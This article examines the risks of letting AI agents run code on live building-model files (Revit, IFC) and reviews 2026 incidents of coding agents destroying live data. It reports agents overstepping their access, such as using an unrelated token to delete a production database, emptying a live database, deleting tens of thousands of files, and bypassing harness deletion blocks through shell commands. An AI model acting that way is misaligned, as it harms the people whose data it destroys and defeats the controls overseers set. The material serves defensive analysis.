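# Running AI-generated code on live engineering and building project files: the risks and the sandboxes that limit them

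## Live project files, and how an AI agent runs code on them

Architects and engineers keep the design of a building in a digital model. Since the mid-2020s they have been able to connect that model to an AI agent, a language model that uses tools in a loop and chooses each step based on the result of the last. The agent writes a short program that either runs inside the design software, called the host application, or works directly on a saved model file. Examples of host applications are Revit (Autodesk's building design application) and Blender (a free 3D modelling application). The code often changes a live file, the working copy that a project team relies on. It can finish without reporting an error and still leave the file wrong, and colleagues may build on the mistake for weeks before anybody notices.

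### What a building model holds

Building information modelling (BIM) means storing a building as typed objects with properties and relationships as well as shapes. A drawing shows a wall as lines, while a building model records that the object is a wall, where it stands and what it connects to. buildingSMART maintains the open standard for building data, and its *IFC 4.3.2* documentation lists standard wall properties that include fire rating, acoustic rating, thermal transmittance and whether the wall bears load. buildingSMART's *IfcWall* defines an opening for a door or window as a separate object that a named relationship attaches to the wall, so a wall with one door is at least three linked objects.

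These links outnumber the objects. *BIM-Edit* (Nithyanantham, Kujat and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of editing tasks, used realistic house models that averaged about 615 elements and 2,089 relations. Its example of a small edit is moving a window, which also requires moving the opening that the window fills. The opening is a dependent element, which means it must change when another object does.

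Industry Foundation Classes (IFC) is the open file standard for exchanging such models. The usual IFC file is plain text that lists each object with its attribute values in a set order, as buildingSMART explains. Programs from different makers can read it, and with the open-source library IfcOpenShell, a few lines of Python can open and change it with no design program running. Revit has its own proprietary format, which an agent can normally reach only through Revit. *A Building as a Repository* (Kuklev, 2026) describes a Revit document as persistent and mutable, with a programming interface (API, the set of commands that a program offers to other code) that runs inside Revit's own process and handles one thing at a time. This difference matters for safety because an agent can work on a copy of an IFC file in a bare, isolated Python process, while an isolated environment for a Revit model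 has to include a working copy of Revit.

In a Revit team project, each person works in a local copy of one central model, and Autodesk's *Workflow* guide recommends making a fresh copy every day. Other teams link to what the first team shares. For example, a structural engineer places the architect's published model beneath their own.

Calculations also use data from the model. Axotopia's *Axoworks Revit MCP Logic Engine for AnythingLLM*, an experimental open-source connector, takes floor areas from the model, calculates the percentage of the lot that the building covers, and measures the setback, the shortest distance from the outer walls to the property line. Moving a ten-metre outer wall by 300 mm changes the area of the room behind it by three square metres and may reduce the setback below the legal minimum. *Automatic Building Code Review* (2025) describes agents that extract building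 data from an exported file and pass it to a compliance checker without manual intervention. Because nobody retypes the numbers, people lose that chance to notice an odd one.

### One request, from the prompt to the shared model

Suppose a designer selects a wall in Revit and types "move this wall 300 mm" into an AI client, a program such as Claude Desktop through which people talk to a language model. The client reaches Revit through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI clients call tools offered by other software. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) describes how the work is divided. The client sends the language model the request, the conversation so far and a description of every available tool. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools. The client turns that into a message for an MCP server, a small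 program that calls the underlying software and sends back the result.

One sentence from the designer usually leads to several such rounds. *BIBIMBAP* (2026), another benchmark of building-model edits, gives the example "Delete all doors on the first floor." The agent may first write code to find which storey is the first floor and which doors belong to it, then write code to delete them. For the wall, a first call would look up which element the designer has selected. That request also leaves out the direction of the move, so the model has to ask or guess.

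An add-in, an extension loaded inside Revit, has to carry out the edit. In the set-up that Peng tested at an architecture firm, described in *Giving AI actual write access in Revit*, Claude sent requests through MCP to pyRevit, an add-in that executes Python, which then called the Revit API. Revit accepts changes only through supported routes such as commands and events, and Autodesk's *Transactions* guide warns that an attempt from an outside thread throws an exception. Requests therefore wait in a queue on Revit's main thread. Axotopia reports delays of 30 to 60 seconds or more on complex queries, and an AI client that gives up after 30 seconds may send the same request again. Axotopia's connector only reads the model, so a repeated request wastes time and at worst freezes the connection. But if the request is "move by 300 mm", and the first attempt went through but the reply was lost,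 repeating it leaves the wall 600 mm from where it started. Kuklev's software marks such a case as unconfirmed and requires a check of the model before any retry.

The add-in then opens a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect as a whole or not at all. According to Autodesk's *Transaction Class* reference, code can change a Revit document only while a transaction is open, and the changes become part of the document only when the code commits the transaction. If the resulting model would be invalid, Revit may reject the commit and roll back all the changes. A valid model can still contain design errors, such as a wall in the wrong place.

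After the commit, the wall has moved only on the designer's screen. Saving writes the change to the local file. Synchronising sends it to the central model, and Autodesk's *Synchronize with the Central Model* explains that the same operation copies other team members' changes back. Colleagues then receive the moved wall when they next update their own copies.

### Where a person can still stop it

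The first chance to stop a tool call comes before it is sent. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the standard, states that there should always be a human "with the ability to deny tool invocations", and that clients should show the tool's inputs before sending them. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, and the page leaves the form of interaction to whoever builds the client, so some designers will see a prompt for every call and others will see none.

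An add-in's developer can give the user a second chance to reject a change by including a confirmation dialog, which Revit does not add by itself. Autodesk's sample code for transactions makes the change, then opens a dialog where the user clicks OK to commit it or Cancel to roll it back. The user can then judge the actual edit, which is easier than judging a page of code.

Once the code has committed, the designer can undo the move or close the file without saving if they notice a problem. After a save, a team can still return a local or central model to an earlier state (except central models on Autodesk's server-based system), because Revit keeps backups. Autodesk's *Workshared Project Rollback* describes one for each local save and each synchronisation.

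An agent's bad edit is harder to undo once it has been synchronised to the shared model. A team can restore an earlier version of a cloud model, but anyone who has the model open at the time then holds a copy that no longer matches. Autodesk's *Central Model Has Been Restored (Revit Cloud Worksharing)* warns these users that they will lose all changes made since their last synchronisation, and advises saving a separate copy first and carrying the work over. One bad edit can therefore take several people an afternoon to recover from. The agent may also synchronise without waiting for the designer, because code with full access can call the Revit API's commands for saving and synchronising.

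### Free code and typed tools

MCP does not settle what kind of tool a server offers. A code-execution tool accepts any code that the model writes and runs it. To move the wall, an agent might send this (an invented example, in Python):

```python
with db.Transaction("Move wall"):
    ElementTransformUtils.MoveElement(
        doc, ElementId(418220), XYZ(0.98425, 0, 0))
```

The odd number is 300 mm converted to feet, the unit in which Revit stores lengths. If the model had written 300, the code would have specified a move of 300 feet. The first line uses *Transaction*, a helper from Revit Python Wrapper that commits changes when the code finishes and rolls them back if the code raises an exception. A move of the wrong distance may not raise an exception, so the helper could commit it.

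A typed tool performs one defined operation with checked parameters. For the same edit the agent would send:

```json
{ "name": "move_wall",
  "arguments": { "wall_id": 418220,
                 "direction": "+x",
                 "distance_mm": 300 } }
```

Here a developer wrote the code beforehand, including the conversion to feet, and the model only supplies the values. The tool can refuse a distance above some limit or an identifier that does not belong to a wall. MCP requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but this has little effect on a code-execution tool, because its only input is a piece of text and almost any text will pass.

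Kuklev's software does extensive checking of this kind. It offers 83 typed operations, accepts lengths only in millimetres, and rejects a door whose host is not a wall before Revit is involved. If a name matches several objects, it returns the candidates instead of taking the first. One of these rules followed a defect in real use, in which a move operation accepted a reference to a type of object instead of an actual object and crashed the command in Revit. Typed tools can also have bugs, and a well-formed request can still name the wrong wall. Kuklev separates three claims that a single success message tends to merge: that the program is valid, that the change was committed, and that the building is what the designer wanted. A typed tool helps mostly with the first. Kuklev has specified a test of whether agents do better work with his operations than with free C# (the usual language for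 Revit add-ins), but has not run it.

Developers still often choose free code, partly because a single code-execution tool reaches a large design program's whole interface on the first day. That interface covers far more than anyone can wrap in typed tools one by one. Peng wanted the agent to be able to do whatever a Python script or C# add-in can do to a model, whereas Autodesk's official tools, in Peng's tests, could not edit existing geometry. Nithyanantham and colleagues gave the agents in their benchmark one code-execution tool to provide "a broad and flexible action space" and to test how well general coding ability carries over to building models. In the product that contains Kuklev's software, 74.0% of 407 tool calls logged in May and June 2026 were free-form C#, even though a developer was building the alternative. These figures cover one product over two months, so they are weak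 evidence about the industry as a whole.

Low-level tools are less reliable for jobs that come up often. Axotopia built a single tool for lot coverage after its agent failed at the calculation when it had to string several calls together. Many servers will probably end up with both low-level and high-level tools. *A Modular Reference Architecture for MCP-Servers Enabling Agentic BIM Interaction* (Heimig-Elschner, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design, with low-level tools that run code and high-level tools that bundle common modelling tasks.

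### Three kinds of harm, and four ways to limit them

The harm specific to this field is wrong project data, such as a wall in the wrong place, a missing fire rating, or an opening left behind by a deleted door. Silent damage is a wrong or unrequested change that the software does not report.

Damage to the rest of the computer is a known risk of coding agents in general. An add-in runs with the rights of the person who started Revit, so a script inside it can delete a folder or overwrite another project on the office server. Revit's transactions cannot undo this damage because they guard only the Revit model. Microsoft's *How to* guide to transactions in a different modelling product describes a similar limit, where transactions govern the model store and cannot undo changes to outside files or databases.

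Data can also leave the firm without any malicious code. Whatever a tool returns goes to the language model, and if an AI company runs that model, the company receives any room names, floor plans or client address in the output. Even a read-only tool, which cannot change the project file, may therefore expose data about the whole building. Axotopia supports models that run on the firm's own machines partly for this reason.

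The main protections cover different risks. A sandbox is an environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact. It protects the computer and can block network traffic, but the code can still make bad edits to any file placed inside it. A transaction, described above, keeps a half-finished edit out of the model. A snapshot is a saved state that a file or system can be restored to, and Revit's backups are a simple form of it. Staging keeps changes separate from the live file until someone accepts them.

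In the design by Heimig-Elschner and colleagues, a closed container loads the building model, edits it, and writes the result to storage that keeps every version. The container also returns a list of changes, which a person could read before anyone uses the new file. Their prototype works on IFC files through IfcOpenShell. Revit and other programs would each need their own adapter.

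## How an edit can run without error and still damage the model

When an agent's code finishes, the tool that ran it usually returns a short message reporting success or an error. If the agent has just added a door to a corridor wall in Revit, "success" might mean that the program was valid, in that it referred to a real wall and gave a door width within the permitted range. It might mean that Revit committed the change and that the door, read back from the model, matches the specification. Or it might mean that the building is correct, with the door in the wall the designer intended and the fire rating a corridor needs.

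Kuklev keeps these claims apart because each needs a different check. A program can test validity without opening Revit, but only Revit can confirm a commit. To establish correctness, a person or independent software must separately compare the result with the request and the building rules. Kuklev's software records each outcome as a combination of the execution status, the readback result and the result of the independent check. Of the 100 combinations, 31 can logically occur. Only one of those is an accepted result, in which Revit confirmed the commit, the readback matched and the independent check passed. A flag with two values could not distinguish the other 30 from one another.

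### Seven silent failures

Kuklev lists seven ways that code that writes to a program like Revit can go wrong silently. Code can be free of type errors and still contain all seven. The list comes from the design and defect records of his own project, not a systematic study of agent failures, so it doesn't show how often these problems occur.

One way code can damage a model without raising an error is by guessing which object to use. It searches for an object, finds no match or several, and picks one anyway. In Kuklev's worked example, an agent asks for "Level 1" in a building whose storeys are called "Ground Floor" and "First Floor". An American designer would probably mean the ground floor, a British one perhaps the floor above. Code that picks the closest name puts the walls on one of them and reports success. Language models write fallbacks like this. In a test run by Nithyanantham and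 colleagues, GPT-5.4 Pro had to find a wall by the walls it touched. Its code looked for recorded connections and, if it found none, switched to a rough test of whether the walls' outlines overlapped on plan. If the code could not work out where a wall stood, it discarded the error and carried on.

A hidden default fills in a value that nobody chose. If an agent creates a room in Revit without specifying its height, Revit uses a default, usually 8 feet (2,438 mm). Kuklev's rule checker requires a ceiling height of at least 2,500 mm, so the room will almost always fail the check. A default can also change how an object behaves later. If somebody raises the storey above, a wall whose top the agent tied to that storey will follow it, but a wall with only a height in millimetres will not. Reading the code afterwards may not reveal the default, because Kuklev's software produces identical C# whether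 a wall's height is left out or set to 3,000 mm. Nithyanantham and colleagues told their agents to use sensible defaults and "never ask for confirmation". That suits an automated benchmark, but on a live file the designer may never learn which values the agent made up.

Software can also count a check that never ran as a pass. Kuklev's software does not re-check the rooms beside a moved wall because it keeps no index from walls to rooms, but it lists this gap for the user. On his demonstration house, the rule checker could evaluate only 7 of its 20 rules about whether a home is fit to live in. A report that printed only violations would make the other 13 look like passes.

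Some checks run but can never fail. Kuklev found one in his own code for creating walls, which checked the geometry by reading back a parameter that the same code had just written. Such a check can confirm that a field contains 3,000 without measuring the wall. IfcOpenShell makes a similar mistake easy. According to skills.sh's *ifcos impl validation*, a page of instructions for AI agents, the library's validation function logs problems instead of raising an exception. A script that relies on exceptions to detect problems will therefore approve every file that the function finishes checking.

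If a reply is lost, an agent can repeat an edit that Revit has already made. An internal audit of Kuklev's project found a case in which a write request without an identifying number created the same element twice, and he has since fixed the defect. An agent can also assume an edit succeeded when Revit committed nothing, and its next step then relies on an element, such as a door, that does not exist.

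Software can miss elements when it reads a model back. Revit divides shared models into worksets, groups of elements that a user can leave closed. Kuklev describes a real document in which his software found 11 elements instead of 2,016, with no warning, because 17 worksets were closed. An agent that counted the doors in that document, or looked for a free room number, would have worked from about half a percent of its elements.

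The last of the seven is the outdated premise, where a decision was right when the agent read the model but is wrong by the time the agent acts. Suppose an agent sees that a partition has no doors and plans to delete it, but a colleague adds a door first. The partition still has the same identifier, so the deletion runs without error, and Revit removes the door too.

Most of these seven concern what the agent knows about the model: which object it found, who chose a value, and whether a change went through. They barely cover objects that should have changed along with the target, except through checks that never ran. These dependent objects cause a lot of trouble in IFC files.

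### What has to follow a change in an IFC file

*Learning to Edit IFC Building Models* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes IfcGym, an environment for training and testing agents that edit IFC files. IfcGym checks whether the file is still valid, whether the requested change happened, whether dependent elements changed accordingly, and whether everything else stayed the same. To write the third check, the researchers had to work out which elements move automatically when a wall is moved.

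The effect of an edit depends on how the file stores positions. IFC can place one object relative to another, so moving the second also moves the first. Rooms, which IFC calls spaces, have their own shapes. A space boundary records that a particular wall borders a particular room, and often includes the surface where they meet. A wall joint records that two walls connect.

| Part of the model | When code moves a wall | What the code still has to do |
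|---|---|---|
| Opening placed relative to the wall, with its door | Moves with the wall | Nothing |
| Opening or door with its own absolute position | Stays behind | Move each one separately |
| Shape of the room next to the wall | Keeps its old edge | Move the corners that lay on the old wall face |
| Surface of the space boundary | Stays with the room | Move it to the new wall face |
| End of a joined wall | Stays where it was | Lengthen or shorten that wall |

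The same instruction can therefore work in one file and leave a door hanging in mid-air in another, depending on which program exported the file.

Code that deletes a door can also damage the model, because the opening remains unless the code removes it too. IFC permits openings without doors, since many buildings have them, so no program can tell from the file alone whether the opening is deliberate. For a new door, *BIBIMBAP* tests that an opening cuts the wall and that the door fills that opening.

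Many of these links repeat information that the shapes already contain. *Validation and Inference of Geometrical Relationships in IFC*, a 2020 conference paper, points out that software could probably work out many of IFC's connection records from geometry, because they describe nearness, containment and neighbourhood. An edit can therefore change one record of a fact and leave the other unchanged.

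Nithyanantham and colleagues published a run in which an edit appears to have damaged the building model without causing an error. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to lengthen a wall from 8.51 to 10.85 m. Claude inspected the wall in five rounds, correctly changed three values that have to agree (the length of the profile, the centre of the profile and the end of the wall's axis) and reported success. The edit scored full marks for shape and properties but only 0.47 out of 1 for relations, because Claude had not revisited the wall's joints with its neighbours. A reviewer who looked only at the wall would have missed this and approved the edit. The scoring compares each result with a single target file and can penalise an acceptable alternative, so the exact score matters less than the omission.

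An agent cannot update links that the file does not contain. Zhang and colleagues tested on 13 real projects. Eight had no space boundaries, and six of those also had no wall joints. Without space boundaries, code that looks up which rooms a wall borders gets an empty list, and must either work out the answer from the geometry or leave the rooms unchanged. Missing links can also cause a checker to wrongly fail an edit. In one of these projects, an agent moved a wall and adjusted a basement room that touched it. IfcGym failed the edit for changing an unrelated object because the file did not link the room to the wall. A building-modelling practitioner who reviewed the result found it acceptable.

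### Shared data, units and replacement objects

An IFC file can store a point or a profile once and let several objects refer to it. Code that edits one wall's profile can therefore also change a second wall, perhaps on another floor, without raising an error. Property sets can be shared too, so writing a new fire rating into a set used by twenty walls changes the rating of all twenty. Doors and windows often share the geometry of their type. Zhang and colleagues' editing tools make a private copy of any shared part before changing it. An agent that uses IfcOpenShell directly has to make that copy itself.

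Confusing a file's units can cause errors of very different sizes. Of the 13 projects, eight used metres, four millimetres and one feet. If a designer asks to move a wall 300 mm and the code adds 0.3 to its position, the result is right in a file that uses metres. In a millimetre file, the wall moves only 0.3 mm, so it looks as if nothing happened. In the file that uses feet, it moves 91 mm, which is far enough to look like a real edit but is still wrong. Believable errors like this are more dangerous than absurd ones, such as a wall 300 metres from the house, because they attract less attention.

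Checking the type of a number does not solve this. In a test of 42 programs, Kuklev's millimetres-only software accepted a wall height of 3.0, which was almost certainly meant as three metres. It raised no error for a wall three millimetres high because Kuklev had given it a rule about units but none about plausible heights.

Code can also replace an object when it should have edited it. Suppose an agent widens a door by deleting it and drawing a new one. The new door may have the right shape and position, but the old one had links to its type, material and properties, and a thorough deletion tool, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, removes them all. Unless the code copies them over, the new door has no fire rating or hardware specification. It also has a new identifier, so a comment or maintenance record that pointed to the old door now points to nothing. The file can still be valid,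 because the IFC schema requires very little information about a door. Revit itself may create a new element when an element's type is changed, so Kuklev's software checks afterwards whether the identity has changed.

### A wall that moves 300 mm

In an invented example, a clinic has a waiting room and a treatment room side by side. Each is 5 m long and 4 m wide, with a floor area of 20 m². The wall between them is 4 m long and 100 mm thick. The designer asks for more space in the waiting room, and an agent moves the wall 300 mm towards the treatment room by changing one coordinate in the IFC file. The door in the wall moves with it, and the code finishes without an error.

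The moved strip measures 4 m by 0.3 m, or 1.2 m², so the waiting room should now have 21.2 m² and the treatment room 18.8 m². But the file stores each room's shape separately from the wall, and nobody has edited those shapes, so both still measure 20 m². The waiting room's shape stops 300 mm short of the new wall face, which leaves a strip of floor that belongs to no room. The treatment room's shape extends through the wall and 200 mm past the other side.

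The file may also store the area as a plain number, in what IFC calls a quantity set, and that number is still 20. Even a program that compares the stored area with the area of the room shape would find that they match.

An area schedule is a table of rooms and their floor areas that software generates from this data. The clinic's schedule lists two rooms at 20.0 m² each, but the correct areas are 21.2 and 18.8 m². Both pairs total 40.0 m², so comparing totals before and after the edit will not reveal the error.

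*BIBIMBAP* notes that cost estimates and rentable area are based on such quantities. The estimate below uses invented prices of €50 per square metre for carpet in the waiting room and €150 per square metre for resin flooring in the treatment room.

| | Area in the file | Cost from the file | Correct area | Correct cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting room, carpet | 20.0 m² | €1,000 | 21.2 m² | €1,060 |
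| Treatment room, resin | 20.0 m² | €3,000 | 18.8 m² | €2,820 |
| Total | 40.0 m² | €4,000 | 40.0 m² | €3,880 |

The €120 error in the total is small, and it would be zero if both rooms had carpet. The errors in the individual rooms matter more. If the contractor orders carpet from the schedule, the order will be 1.2 m² short for the waiting room, and nobody will notice until the fitter lays it. If the client's brief requires at least 19 m² for a treatment room, the schedule will show the room passing comfortably when it fails. By the time someone finds the mistake, the structural engineer and the building services designer may have worked around the new wall, and moving it back will be expensive.

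This mistake is more likely in an exported file than inside Revit, which normally recalculates a room's area when its walls move. Correcting the shapes in an IFC file can still leave its stored quantities out of date. The editing tools of Zhang and colleagues do not recalculate quantity sets, and their four tests do not compare them. An agent could move the wall, both rooms and all the boundaries, pass every test, and still leave a room whose shape measures 21.2 m² with a stored area of 20 m². Two programs opening the file could then list different areas for the same room.

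### Why exceptions, validation and a look at the model miss it

An exception means that the computer could not carry out an instruction. The computer can always change a coordinate from 5.0 to 5.3, so the clinic edit raises no exception. This limits what an agent can repair on its own, because agents rely heavily on error messages to correct their work. Kuklev takes seriously the objection that current models write good C#, and that an agent which compiles its code, reads the errors and tries again will usually get it running. He answers that such a loop "cannot repair what compiles". That seems right for a loop that relies only on error messages, but a designer can also tell an agent to inspect its result.

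*Rethinking Scientific Modeling* (2026) examined failures in structural-analysis programs written by language models. Among the programs that would not run, 95.7% of failures came from a missing closing quotation mark. That error stops the program at once and can be fixed in seconds. But many programs that did run described structures that broke engineering limits, mostly because they would sway too far sideways.

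Schema validation compares a file with the IFC standard. The official validation service from buildingSMART first checks the file's syntax, according to its *User Guide*. It then checks that objects have the required attributes, of the right type and in the right number, and that they obey the schema's rules and further rules agreed among software makers. These checks catch real damage. One model tested by Zhang and colleagues made a storey part of itself. Their structural check is designed to stop this error, which would have sent geometry software into an endless loop.

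But the service receives only one file, without the earlier version or the designer's request, so it cannot detect that a wall moved and two rooms did not, or that a wall is in the wrong place. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, code writes a property into a set whose name ends in a stray space. The file remains valid, but software that searches for the proper name does not find the new value. If the property was a fire rating, the wall may appear in the fire schedule with its old rating or with none.

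Some validation goes further than this. buildingSMART's *Validation Service Rule Definitions* include rules that check whether the stored description of an alignment, the route line of a road or railway, agrees with its geometry. Such a rule finds contradictions between two records, so it would miss the error in the clinic, where each room's shape and stored area agree but are both out of date. To catch this, a rule would have to compare the rooms with the wall.

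Looking at the model mainly helps catch obvious mistakes. Zhang and colleagues asked a practitioner to judge 30 edits using before-and-after views with the changed elements highlighted, along with lists of the changes. The practitioner reached a verdict on 21 and agreed with the automatic tests on 19 of those. The views were not enough to judge the other nine, usually because they did not show a necessary dimension or the practitioner could not identify an element. For example, the practitioner could not tell that an agent had made an opening 1.00 m wide instead of the required 1.20 m. The study used one reviewer and a small sample, and the highlighting and lists gave more help than a designer gets from glancing at the screen.

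Someone glancing at the clinic would see a wall in exactly the right place. The errors are in the rooms, which are volumes of air that 3D viewers often hide. Nithyanantham and colleagues mention a case that could have worse consequences, in which two structural beams look as if they touch but do not.

### What a transaction catches

Suppose the door in the clinic had its own absolute position, and the code moved the wall but crashed before moving the door. A transaction around both steps would put the wall back. But if the code leaves out the rooms entirely, it finishes without an error and the transaction commits the incorrect edit.

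Large jobs can weaken this protection. Kuklev's software splits long programs into chunks, each with its own transaction. If the third chunk fails, the first two stay in the model, so a tower might have only its lower floors. The software also suppresses Revit's warning dialogs, because an unanswered dialog could cancel a run. This is reasonable for unattended work, but a designer making the same edit by hand would see the warnings.

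A transaction can stop a wrong result if the code tests that result before committing. Kuklev's generated code can read new elements back while the transaction is still open and cancel everything if one does not match its specification. The same approach would work for the clinic, using an IfcGym test that requires the edge of a room to lie within 20 mm of the moved wall's face. If run before the commit, this test would find the 300 mm gap beside the waiting room and cancel the move. But it would first need to identify which rooms to measure. In the eight projects without space boundaries, a test that relied on those boundaries to identify rooms would find none and would not stop the move.

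## Reported accidents with agents on live data

In most publicly reported accidents, an agent deletes something large and somebody notices within minutes, whereas the clinic's wrong floor areas could go unnoticed for weeks. Four cases from 2026 involve two databases, a folder of program code and a finished television series. None took place in design software, and in the television case an agent may have played no part. They still matter for models of buildings because they show how an agent with a routine task can reach data that nobody meant it to touch.

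### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the firm's founder, Crane, posted on X about 30 hours later. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the firm's test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for an access token for Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, and found one in an unrelated file. It used that token to send a single request to delete the storage volume that held the database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

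Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also permitted deletions. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest remaining copy was three months old. Crane noticed almost at once and wrote to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

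The post appeared before PocketOS got its data back two days later, as *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports. Railway's statements support the technical part of Crane's account. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes a Railway blog post saying that deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately, while deletions on the web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since extended the delay to the programming interface. A Railway employee had already described the difference in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), after a customer lost a volume on 13 April. Nothing in that thread suggests that an AI agent was involved, and a person's own script would have had the same result.

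Later retellings changed some details. Mallett reports a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long Railway had gone without saying whether it could recover the data. By then customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps. Mallett also says Anthropic operates Cursor, but Cursor is not an Anthropic product, though it was running an Anthropic model. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, says the agent deleted the company's code, but it deleted a database.

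The "confession" in Crane's title is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. When Crane asked, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, based on the conversation. The command itself, which Crane also printed, is a better record. The agent also said it had broken a safety rule, but the rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume with a web request to Railway.

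The part of this case about backups is probably the most useful to a design office. A firm that keeps its Revit backups on the same server share as the model, with the same access rights, could lose both to one script.

### A live database in place of a test one, July 2026

In July a developer gave an agent full access on purpose, whereas nobody at PocketOS had meant to let the agent delete a volume. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The task was to rework the comparison pages of a personal website. The developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, hosted on Supabase, and let it run commands and fix problems on its own.

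The agent used Prisma, a toolkit for managing databases, to compare two versions of the database's structure. To make the comparison, Prisma empties and rebuilds a scratch copy called a "shadow" database. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead. Prisma emptied that database, as designed, and began rebuilding it from outdated instructions. The reset affected all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the old instructions did not mention them.

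The command is called *migrate diff*, so a person asked to approve it could easily have mistaken it for a harmless comparison. The damage depended entirely on one address. The same mistake can happen with building models. A test script that clears its model before each run will clear a live model if an agent passes it the wrong path.

According to the developer, who is the only source for this account, the agent stopped after a few minutes, checked for damage and reported what it had done. Backups restored part of the data, and the developer could reconstruct much of the rest from other sources, but the site still needed rebuilding.

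### 48,000 files behind a link, September 2026

Another developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses old stock-option prices. Part of the job was to rebuild a test environment that contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted live working files they led to. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that 48,218 files were deleted in 103 seconds.

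The deletion also wrecked the project's git repository, so the developer could not restore the files from it. Other Reddit users criticised the lack of a remote backup. Neither article makes clear how soon the developer noticed. The two articles amount to one source, because SC Media UK summarises TechRadar, which relies on a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted.

The route is still plausible, because a program that deletes a folder's contents has to check whether each entry is a real folder or a link, and this is easy to forget. In a forum thread on OpenAI's coding agent, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user reported losing about 240 GB after moving the Downloads and Documents folders to a second drive and leaving the usual locations pointing there. This looks similar, although the user did not establish the cause. Another user in the thread asked Codex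 to remove unneeded files from a project folder. It deleted some 700 GB from the laptop's main drive, and the user noticed only when errors appeared for files that Codex lacked permission to delete.

An architect's project folder may contain a link to the office's shared library of doors, windows and furniture. An agent that follows the link while clearing out the project folder would empty the library for every project that uses it.

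### The television edit, October 2026

On 14 October, unnamed sources told the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server holding a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted the whole season. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) puts the loss at many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about an AI. It postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

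TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the series by mistake and that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed a failed backup for the loss. The raw footage survived, so editors can assemble the season again.

Both versions rely on people's statements. The first comes from anonymous sources, and nobody has published a command, a log or even the agent's name. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that no report explains what the agent was supposed to do on the server. TV4's version comes from a named executive, but the company has a reputation to protect. On present evidence, the case should not be counted as an agent accident. It probably will be anyway, since several headlines attributed the deletion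 to an agent and Prada's article presents the deletion as fact beneath a subheading that includes TV4's denial.

### 290 reports about coding agents

The four cases above are too few to show which causes are common. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. All four cases above happened later. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report faults to developers. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

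The reports concern 13 harnesses, the programs that carry out a model's tool calls, such as Claude Code or Cursor. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Copilot for 28, but this does not show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because the study did not measure how much people use each harness or how readily they complain about it.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They worked through 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own and reviewed its output. One report can have several causes, so the counts in this table overlap.

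| Where the failure lay | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Took an action that did not match the request | 130 |
| Model | Did not follow an instruction | 56 |
| Model | Followed instructions that an attacker had planted | 21 |
| Harness | Had safeguards that failed or got in the way of the work | 147 |
| Harness | Applied fixed rules that were too loose or too strict | 130 |
| User | Let the agent act without asking | 80 |
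| User | Approved a prompt that did not show the effect | 31 |

In 76 reports of wrong actions, the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that it should have archived. In 50, it went beyond the request. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Another 27 reports involved a badly formed command. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developer's hard drive* (2026) describes this kind of accident, in which a user asked Codex for a script to remove temporary Python folders. A misplaced backslash in the script led Windows to misread the path, and the script emptied the whole drive.

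Instructions failed in two ways. Sometimes the model broke a rule that was still in its context, the text it works from. In 28 reports, the harness had dropped the rule when it shortened a long conversation, a problem that a better model would not fix.

The most frequently reported safeguard failure, with 77 reports, was what Zhong and colleagues call the shell loophole. A harness can block its own file-deletion tool from touching certain files, but the agent can still delete them with an ordinary system command. A Revit server that offers typed tools alongside a code-execution tool has the same gap. Even if the server blocks the *move_wall* tool from shifting a wall by 50 metres, the agent can write three lines of Python that do it.

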